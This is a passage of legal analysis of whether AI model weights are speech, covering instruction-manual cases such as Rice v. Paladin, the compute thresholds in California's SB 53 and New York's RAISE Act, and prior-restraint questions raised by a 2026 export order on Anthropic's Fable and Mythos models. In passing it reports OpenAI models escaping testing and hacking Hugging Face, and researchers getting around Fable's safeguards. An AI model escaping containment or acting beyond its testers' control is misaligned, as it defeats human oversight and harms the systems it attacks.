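The Fourth Circuit reversed. Luttig pointed out that *Brandenburg* protects "mere abstract teaching" that violence is right or necessary. The trial judge had overlooked the word "abstract" and so had protected the teaching of techniques too. Luttig conceded that the Supreme Court's short opinion was easy to misread. But he argued that applying its test whenever someone used words to commit a crime would transform the criminal law, since people also use words to commit blackmail and perjury. He added that, given what Paladin had conceded, he could not have dismissed the case even under *Brandenburg*.

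Paladin later said it had meant only that it could foresee criminals buying the book. Luttig replied that even without the concessions, a jury could infer that Paladin intended to help them. The book described itself as an instruction book on murder and urged readers to commit it. The catalogue advertised it as a way to learn a professional's methods. Luttig also thought a jury could find that the book had no genuine lawful use. He thought a jury could take the catalogue's label, "For academic study only!", as a joke meant to attract buyers.

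He limited the ruling. The First Amendment might well bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information, because publishers with large, mixed audiences could not operate under that risk. He assumed that a news report, however detailed, could never be grounds for liability. He also did not expect liability when someone copies a crime from a film or novel. He did not rule on manuals for activities that are always or sometimes lawful, but thought that suits over them would rarely succeed without strong evidence of intent.

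Luttig called the case "unique in the law", largely because of the concessions. A critical article, Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit*, joked that the concessions may have "aided and abetted the judges" who ruled against Paladin. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1998 and the parties settled in 1999, so no jury decided what Paladin had really intended.

### The federal law on teaching bomb-making

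Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing anyone who distributed information on making explosives while intending or knowing that it "will be used" for a federal crime. Another senator pointed out that explosives companies teach people to make explosives for legitimate reasons, and commentators doubted the proposal was constitutional. In 1996 Congress dropped it and asked the Justice Department for a study.

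In its April 1997 report, whose conclusions Luttig quoted at length, the department advised that the First Amendment would impose "substantial constraints" on any indiscriminate ban on bomb-making information. The government generally may not punish people for passing on truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous. But it may punish someone who passes on the information to help with a crime.

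In 1999, Congress passed a law restricting the sharing of information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical weapons. It prohibits teaching or distributing the information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving the information to a person while knowing that that person intends to use it for such a crime. Violations carry up to 20 years in prison. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* shows that the provision is still in force.

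The second offence is narrower than Feinstein's version. A chemistry lecturer commits it if a student announces a plan to blow up a building and the lecturer carries on explaining explosives to them. Being sure that some former student will eventually misuse the lesson is not enough.

### What the courts look for

The defendant's state of mind matters most, but how much the government must prove about it varies. Knowledge was enough in *Mendelsohn*, where the sellers dealt directly with a man they took for an illegal bookmaker. The bomb-making law also accepts knowledge, provided it concerns a particular recipient. The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, who lost in the Supreme Court, knew which terrorist groups they wanted to train. Luttig doubted that knowledge would be enough against a publisher addressing the public. A court is likely to want more evidence of a criminal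 purpose when a supplier knows less about the people it supplies.

Courts also ask how specific the help was. Freeman was free to tell an audience that taxes were unfair, but not to check a particular person's false return. *Hit Man* named no victim, but it covered every stage of the crime in such detail that Luttig compared the author to an instructor standing beside the killer.

That comparison helped Luttig deal with the gap of more than a year between the speech and the crime in *Rice*. Kennedy and Canby had both asked whether the speech was close to the crime "in time and purpose". Luttig was evidently satisfied by how closely the murders matched the instructions.

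The fourth consideration is whether the material has other uses. Canby thought SOAP had few, and Luttig thought a jury could find that *Hit Man* had none. But Luttig rejected Paladin's argument that instructions lose protection only if they have no other value, since courts had upheld convictions of tax protesters with sincere political aims. He treated the lack of lawful uses mainly as evidence of intent. A supplier can't escape liability by pointing to one innocent customer, but a criminal purpose is much harder to prove when many customers are innocent.

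### A model built for one crime

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open model to prepare false tax returns. It advertises the weights to people who want to hide income, tells them they won't be caught, and answers their questions by email.

The company is in much the same position as Mendelsohn and Bentsen. It knows what its customers are doing, designed the product for that purpose, and helps them use it. It might argue that tax inspectors could study the model, as Paladin argued that police officers could learn from *Hit Man*, but its own advertisements would undermine that defence. A "for research only" notice would not protect it either.

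A prosecutor who charged the company with aiding tax fraud would ordinarily have to show that a customer had used the model to commit it. Mendelsohn and Bentsen's only buyer in the case was a policeman, but the government could still convict them because sending the disk was itself the crime. A legislature could similarly forbid anyone to distribute a model knowing that its main use is fraud. The company that published the original, general-purpose model would be in a different position because fraudsters and everyone else can use that model, much like the pencils in Canby's example.

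Paradis argues that language model weights deserve strict scrutiny, but he thinks the case law would let the government forbid AI systems to generate instructions for tax evasion, drug-making or contract killing. He explains these cases as applications of the *O'Brien* test, which doesn't require the government to prove anyone's intent. Luttig and Canby instead treated the instructions as part of the crime, so their reasoning depends on the speaker's connection to it. If Paradis's explanation were right, the cases would support broader laws than the judges' reasoning does.

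### A general-purpose model that some people misuse

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. People use it to write software, translate letters and study for exams. The developer's tests show that it can also prepare false tax returns, and after a million downloads, somebody has almost certainly used it for that.

The developer knows that some users will use the model to cheat on their taxes, just as the publisher of an accounting textbook knows that some readers will cheat, but it doesn't know which ones. The model has many lawful uses, and it does nothing about taxes until a user asks it to. Luttig's reasoning would protect the developer, because he assumed that a publisher is not liable merely for knowing that somebody might misuse its information.

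A general ban on releasing capable models would apply to both this developer and the tax-fraud company. The government could not defend the ban with *Rice* and *Mendelsohn* alone, because it would be punishing publishers without showing that they meant to help criminals or knew whom they were helping. If weights are speech, the Justice Department's own 1997 advice would also count against such a ban. The government would do better to argue that weights are not speech, or to rely on *Corley* and defend the ban as a content-neutral restriction on what the weights can do.

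It is harder to say whether free speech protection covers a developer that removes a model's safeguards and advertises it as "uncensored". Novelists and security researchers may want such a model as much as fraudsters do, so the word alone is weak evidence of a criminal purpose. An advertisement that also named crimes the model would help with would be stronger evidence.

A legislature might try to punish *reckless* releases, in which a developer knows of a serious danger and publishes anyway. It could point to *Counterman*, in which the Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough to punish a threat. Luttig also noted that a newspaper can be liable for publishing a damaging falsehood with reckless disregard for the truth. But threats and damaging falsehoods have little value, whereas a general-purpose model is useful to most people who download it. The courts in the cases about instructions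 did not decide whether recklessness would be enough.

### Whether a model is a manual or a tool

Unlike a book, a model can carry out a task itself. Someone who tells an AI agent to prepare a false tax return may learn nothing about how to prepare one. As in *Corley* and *Vartuli*, a court could distinguish such software from instructions that a person has to understand. On this view, a model is closer to a tool than to a manual, and the protections that Luttig kept for publishers should not apply.

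In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after relying on the book to decide what was safe to eat. Both had become critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued partly under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a dangerous defect even if it took every possible care. Judge Joseph Sneed refused to apply that rule to a book, reasoning that people might stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake.

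The plaintiffs replied that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be like a compass.

The Third Circuit later cited *Winter* for the view that navigational charts are outside the First Amendment, but *Winter* doesn't go that far. Sneed was deciding who should pay for errors in a book, and no government was trying to stop anyone from publishing it. A company might have to pay for a crash caused by a mistake on its chart and still have a First Amendment right to publish the chart.

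The same weights can serve as both a manual and a tool. A user can ask a model to explain how tax investigators detect false returns and then tell it to fill in a form. A ban on publishing the weights would prevent both uses.

The distinction makes little difference to the company selling the tax-fraud model, because a person can aid a crime by supplying a tool as well as by giving advice. It matters more for the general-purpose model. If weights are merely a tool, a legislature could ban their release regardless of anyone's intent. But a court would first have to hold that weights are not speech, and the cases about instructions don't establish that. Canby came closest when he compared SOAP to flash paper, which illegal bookmakers use for their records because they can burn it instantly in a raid. Even then, he described the federal law as forbidding people to send flash paper across state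 lines only if they intend it for illegal gambling, so selling it to magicians is still legal.

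## Whether a rule should turn on training compute or on capability

A legislature that wants to restrict the release of weights without requiring proof of criminal intent must define which models the law covers. It could use a compute threshold, based on how many operations a developer used to train the model, or a capability trigger, based on what testers find the model can do. The choice matters mainly if a court holds or assumes that the First Amendment covers weights. A compute threshold is then easier to defend as content-neutral but harder to defend as well tailored. A capability trigger can fit the danger more closely, but using some capabilities as triggers would make the law content-based.

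### The thresholds in California and New York

Neither state forbids anyone to publish weights. Both use compute to decide which developers must disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a short report when deploying it, which includes letting others copy or modify it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

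New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing, and to some cheaper models that a developer had distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and these replaced both tests with California's thresholds. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register.

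California's threshold appears to be unchanged since 2025. After its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But in November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still described SB 53 as the only California law of its kind in force. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change.

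Congress could override both laws with a federal statute. The White House has urged it to do so, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but Congress had not acted by early December 2026. A December 2025 executive order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal statute might not change the trigger much. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, uses the same 10^26 threshold, as does a new Illinois law, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

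### Six operations per weight per token

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. For each token, the computer performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result. It then needs about four more operations to calculate how to adjust that weight.

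Training a model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 operations, or 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold. The extra two trillion tokens could be recipes or French poetry, and users might not notice any difference between the two models. The first model could also cross the threshold later if the developer used another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it.

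The number of weights alone is a poor guide to training compute, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If the trillion-weight model used 100 billion weights per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

### Whether a compute threshold is content-neutral

An official can apply a compute threshold using the developer's records, without querying the model. The subject matter of the training data doesn't affect the result. A compute threshold therefore depends even less on content than the sign ordinance in *City of Austin*.

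A developer could answer that the government's purpose matters too. *Reed* left in place the rule that a law with neutral wording can still be content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to what the speech says. If Congress set a limit of 10^26 operations because it feared what people would learn from larger models, the law could be content-based even though the limit refers only to computation. The government could point to other dangers, such as hacking, and argue, as it did in *TikTok*, that Congress would have passed the law for those alone.

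The developer might also object that the law singles out a few publishers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that, because of an exemption, only the largest newspapers paid. A limit on training compute resembles that tax because both burden the materials used to make speech. But Minnesota's only reason for taxing heavy users of ink was to raise money, whereas a large training run is some evidence that a model will be powerful.

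SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would be harder to justify in a ban on publishing model weights. The threshold makes sense for safety frameworks because large companies can more easily afford to write them, but the size of the company that publishes a model's weights doesn't change how dangerous they are.

### Harmless models above the line and dangerous ones below it

When the Biden administration first used the 10^26 figure in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado says xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If these projections hold, a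 threshold meant for a handful of leading companies would apply to many ordinary ones.

Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 5.1 × 10^25 in 16 months. Critics of SB 53 worry that some developers might stay below the threshold on purpose, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 just under 10^26, but that doesn't show that the company was trying to avoid a rule.

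SB 53's definitions leave other gaps that would matter in a law about releasing weights. They cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained solely on virus genomes would be exempt at any size. They also define a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer used. Someone who uses little computing power to strip the safeguards from a published model and then posts the result would probably not qualify, even though the altered weights might be more dangerous than the originals.

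Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

These errors do little harm when the law only requires a report. A ban on release, however, would stop developers from publishing even the harmless models above the threshold. Suppose 30 models exceed the threshold and tests find four of them dangerous. Under intermediate scrutiny, the developers of the other 26 could argue that the ban burdens substantially more speech than necessary, and that testing is the milder alternative. The government might reply that tests miss dangers and that nobody can recall published weights. That is a fair reason to delay a model's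 release while officials examine it, but a weak reason to permanently ban a model that has passed every test.

Failing to cover some dangerous models is usually a smaller legal problem. The Supreme Court repeated in *TikTok* that the government need not address every part of a problem at once. But the government must show that the ban reduces the harm, which is difficult if anyone can download an equally capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

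### Laws that look at capability

The European Union's AI Act already bases a rule on capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities." The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Officials can also designate a model below that threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explain. Developers of systemic-risk models have duties including risk assessment and incident reporting, but the Act does not ban them from publishing weights.

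An American legislature could tailor a rule more narrowly by using compute only as evidence of capability, because a developer could then get a harmless model exempted. The European definition of capability would suit a ban less well, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones and doesn't measure the harm it can do. A ban based on that definition could cover a harmless model that matches the most advanced ones at translation, and could stop covering a model that can disable a power grid once better models overtake it.

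President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, came closer to specifying the danger. As NTIA describes it, the order covered models with tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks posing serious risks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. The definition applied even to models with safeguards, which makes sense for published weights because users can remove the safeguards. NTIA used the definition in its 2024 report and found too little evidence to say either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

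A capability trigger gives developers less warning than a compute trigger. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A developer can plan how much compute it will use, but it learns what a model can do only by testing it, and the result depends on the test. A model that breaks into 3 of 20 test networks today might break into 12 next year when someone connects it to better tools. In the gun-file case, the Third Circuit answered the vagueness claim by saying that a jury can decide what a file does. That answer would be less convincing for a model that succeeds only some of the time, unless the statute specified the test and the score.

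### A model that breaks into computers

Evaluators can test a model's ability to take over computers by connecting it to an isolated network and recording which machines it takes over, without having to read anything it writes. This ability closely resembles the one in *Corley*, which held that a program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a film is not speech.

A developer would reply that a language model uses the same skill, writing text and code, to attack computers and to explain a security flaw to the engineer who has to fix it, so a ban on the weights would stop both. The government has a good answer in *Corley*, where the court upheld an injunction against posting DeCSS even though the program could also teach programmers something.

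The answer is weaker if the rule is triggered by a model's ability to *find* flaws. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says that Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. A list of vulnerabilities is a report, which has no effect until someone acts on it or gives it to another program. The Biden order combined discovery and exploitation in one phrase. A legislature that wanted to rely on *Corley* would do better to base the trigger only on successful break-ins.

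### A model that explains a weapon to a person

A law might instead apply to any model that can explain to a novice how to grow a deadly virus. Such a model harms nobody unless a person reads and understands the explanation. Evaluators would have to ask the model about viruses and grade its answers. A model that explained bread-making equally well would be legal, so the developer would argue that the law is content-based. *Humanitarian Law Project* supports this argument, because the Supreme Court applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny to a law that the plaintiffs would have broken by teaching.

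The government's best reply is that it has banned only a file. Anyone may still write about viruses, and the weights don't contain a particular set of instructions the way a manual does. But the same could be said if the government banned a printing press because it disliked one of the pamphlets the press could print, and the developer could argue that such a ban suppresses that pamphlet along with everything else.

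Officials might measure results instead of grading the model's answers. They could give the model to 50 novices, give 50 others only a search engine, and count how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory exercise. This is better evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the law content-neutral, because the test measures how well the model taught the novices. The rule that lets cities restrict where adult cinemas open because of crime nearby wouldn't help either, since here the harm comes from what the audience learns.

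The government would therefore probably face strict scrutiny for this trigger, though it might still win. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is plainly a compelling interest, and the Court upheld the law in *Humanitarian Law Project* despite the tougher test. The difficulty would be showing that nothing less than a ban would work. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could help with that, because it excludes information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. A ban with the same exception would be less likely to restrict speech for no benefit. But to apply the exception, officials would have to compare the model's output with information available elsewhere, which would confirm that the law depends on content.

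The analysis changes if the model does the laboratory work itself by sending commands to machines that make DNA. A law triggered by that ability would again concern what the weights make equipment do.

### Two sample clauses

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already separates "expert-level assistance" with weapons from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A legislature could turn each into a ban on release:

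> **Clause A.** No person may publish the weights of an AI model that can teach a reader how to make a biological weapon.

> **Clause B.** No person may publish the weights of an AI model that, in the tests in Schedule 1, takes control of at least 5 of 20 protected computers without human help, unless a model whose weights are already public can do the same.

Clause A is more open to challenge. It covers a model because of what a specified reader would learn from it about a specified subject. It also gives no way to measure "teach", so it might cover a model that repeats a biology textbook. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold or strike down AI release rules largely based on how specific they are.

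Clause B applies equally whether the model writes its attacks in readable English or in object code that no person could follow. A developer can run the tests and count the computers. Because the clause makes an exception for capabilities that are already public, the ban does not cover models whose release would add little danger. A court that considered weights speech would probably call the clause content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. The developer could still argue that five computers is too low a bar, or that giving the weights only to vetted security researchers would be enough.

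Clause B does not address biological weapons, which may be the legislature's main concern. If the legislature wants both clauses, it should put them in separate sections and provide that each stands if a court strikes down the other. Otherwise it could lose both, as the government lost its controls on encryption devices in *Bernstein*.

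## Whether government may require permission before weights are released

A legislature could make developers ask permission before releasing a model that meets a definition, instead of banning all such models. In 2025 and June 2026, the Commerce Department required licences for AI models under its export rules, the same rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged over encryption. Neither measure stopped anyone from publishing model weights, but several bills in Congress could.

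### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. It also added model weights to the Commerce Department's export control list for the first time. Under the rule, an American company would have needed a licence to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the rule exempted published weights. If Bernstein had trained an advanced model instead of writing a cipher, he could have posted its weights publicly without a licence, but might have needed one to send them privately to a colleague in Berlin. The rule was much milder on publication than the one he challenged.

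The exemption matches Commerce's usual practice of not applying its regulations to software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this practice to First Amendment values. Commerce has made exceptions for encryption and for files that can directly make a gun, and it would probably have to make another for weights before it could require a licence to publish them.

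In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the whole Diffusion Rule, including its controls on weights, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as one the government had a policy of not enforcing.

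### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and, for selected organisations, Mythos 5, which is essentially the same model without some of the safeguards.

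On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

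Lutnick gave no reasons. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this workaround allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

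Commerce did not put the models on its control list or assign them a classification number. Lutnick relied on two other powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first use of this power against a commercially available AI model. The other lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. That power concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered people with no link to those countries or to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant.

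Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what evidence and criteria he had used, when he had first warned Anthropic, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the interim-controls statute. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export office, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

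On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. He retained the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable the next day.

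In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next developer has little idea what officials will demand.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web (2026)). The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a judge to block. The Commerce Department had similarly relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, before the Ninth Circuit could rehear *Bernstein*.

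### Access to a model and possession of its weights

The order concerned hosted models, and the most serious legal objections to it depend on the fact that users of those models never receive the weights. Commerce advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control such access.

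Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a hosted model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. That worry is real, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Commerce does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A publisher of weights could not rely on the remote-access objection, because everyone who downloads the file has the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The publisher would instead have to rely on the First Amendment or on the exception for published material, which a hosted service can't easily use.

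The June episode offers little support for the argument that researchers express ideas by sharing weights, because nobody was trying to share any. It better supports the case of users who want a copy they can run themselves, because Americans also lost access to Fable under an order that Lutnick had aimed at foreigners. The government could answer that Anthropic chose how to comply. Foreign users abroad would find it harder to bring their own claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights.

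The order is a difficult example to use in arguing that a model's answers express its developer's message. The government objected to answers that Anthropic had trained Fable not to give, so blocking those answers would not have overridden any editorial choice. But Lutnick's order also blocked all the answers Anthropic did want Fable to give.

### Why export controls lose force after publication

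If Fable's weights had been public, Lutnick's letter would have achieved almost nothing. Anthropic could have stopped running the model on its own computers, but it could not have stopped others from running it on theirs. People abroad would already have had copies and could have passed them on without dealing with an American company. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the unreleased weights, since a single company holds them. Another is chips, because running a large model takes a lot of them.

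*The Open-Weight Paradox* compares export controls on AI to restricting access to a factory after someone has posted the blueprints online. The comparison makes the controls look slightly more effective than they are, because anyone who downloads published weights has the finished product and doesn't need a factory to make it.

The main practical argument for requiring permission in advance is that a fine after release may deter other developers but can't recall the weights. Civil liberties groups such as CDT prefer to punish illegal uses afterwards. Advance permission also does little good if a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model. The House members raised this issue when they asked Lutnick whether open-weight models could do what Fable did.

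### Bills on approval, testing and emergency orders

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not yet law, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. In August 2026, Schiff and other Democratic senators called for a "public, durable, and technically grounded" system for evaluating frontier models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

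A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require models trained with more than 10^26 operations to undergo Energy Department testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over their weights on request and could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

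The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a milder framework that would require developers to let a federal centre test each model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

Other proposals would let the government stop a model. A Senate draft would let it block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The July version of the House's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment in an emergency, according to *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's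 2026 article *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*.

An order to shut down a model works well if the model is hosted, but badly once its weights have been published. To keep weights from spreading, officials would have to act before release, and if weights are speech, their order would be a prior restraint.

### If weights are speech

On this assumption, a law that forbids publishing weights until an official approves is a prior restraint, as the *Bernstein* panel held of the encryption rules. But the law might not need every safeguard required in *Freedman*, the film-censorship case.

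In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), people who wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana challenged a rule requiring permits for park events of more than fifty people. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Officials considered matters such as damage to the park and clashes between events, not what anyone planned to say, so the city did not have to go to court to justify each refusal. But it needed standards definite enough to guide its officials and let a judge review their decisions.

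The government would cite *Thomas* if it withheld permission only from models that could break into computers. The *Bernstein* panel applied *Freedman* without deciding whether the encryption rules were content-neutral, but *Thomas*, decided in 2002, made it harder for courts to skip that question. The developer could reply that being refused a licence would stop it from publishing its model anywhere, whereas a group refused a park permit can still speak elsewhere. *Freedman* would apply more directly if officials refused permission because of what readers could learn from a model about viruses.

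Suppose, then, that all of *Freedman* applies to a law requiring approval.

The government would have to prove its case for stopping the release. A law that made the developer prove its model safe, as drug companies must for new medicines, would fail in court.

Officials would also need a short, fixed deadline. The framework that lets a developer release its model if the testing centre runs out of time does well on this point. But the Institute for Security and Technology criticises this feature because the requirement is effective only to the extent that the centre can keep up with new models. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by being slow. Giving it unlimited time would prevent this, but would create the problem for which Maryland's film law was struck down.

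An official who wanted to refuse permission would have to go to court promptly. For example, if a developer submitted its weights on 1 March, a statute could give the agency until 31 March to approve the release or sue. If the agency sued, the developer would have to wait until 30 April for a judge to decide whether the ban should continue during the case, and the statute would require the court to give the case priority. The agency would have time to test the model but couldn't block its release indefinitely by failing to respond.

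Lutnick's June order would have failed on every point if it had applied to weights and if weights were speech. He gave no criteria, set no date for a decision and did not have to go to court.

Even with good procedures, the government would need a reason for refusing permission that satisfied whichever level of scrutiny applied. For a content-based restraint, it might have to show the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that justices have demanded in national security cases. The damage from published weights is hard to repair, but it may not be immediate if criminals need months to turn a model into a working attack. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

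Informal government pressure can also be a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the commission had no power to ban a book.

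The administration's review programme for AI models is formally voluntary, but companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says that by mid-October the framework was still secret and outsiders did not know which models it covered. If officials used such a programme to discourage someone from publishing weights, the publisher could cite *Bantam Books*, but would need evidence of a threat, not merely a request.

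### If weights are not speech

Congress would have far more freedom if weights were not speech. It could make developers prove that their models are safe, give officials a year to decide, and let a refusal stand unless the developer sued. It would need only a rational reason for these rules.

Developers would still have some protection from ordinary law. An agency can't use a power that Congress hasn't given it, and Legion's lawsuit made a central claim of this kind. But Congress has exempted Commerce's export functions from much of the usual law on challenging agencies. If a licensing law relied on those functions, a developer could have trouble getting a judge to review whether a refusal was reasonable. To prevent that, Congress would have to write a right of appeal into the new law.

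The First Amendment would still apply to such a scheme. An official might delay a model because of its answers about an election, or refuse permission unless the developer also withheld a paper. Those decisions would restrict expression even if the weights themselves were not speech. If the criteria were vague and officials gave no written reasons, a developer might never find out why it had been refused.

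### Vagle's proposal

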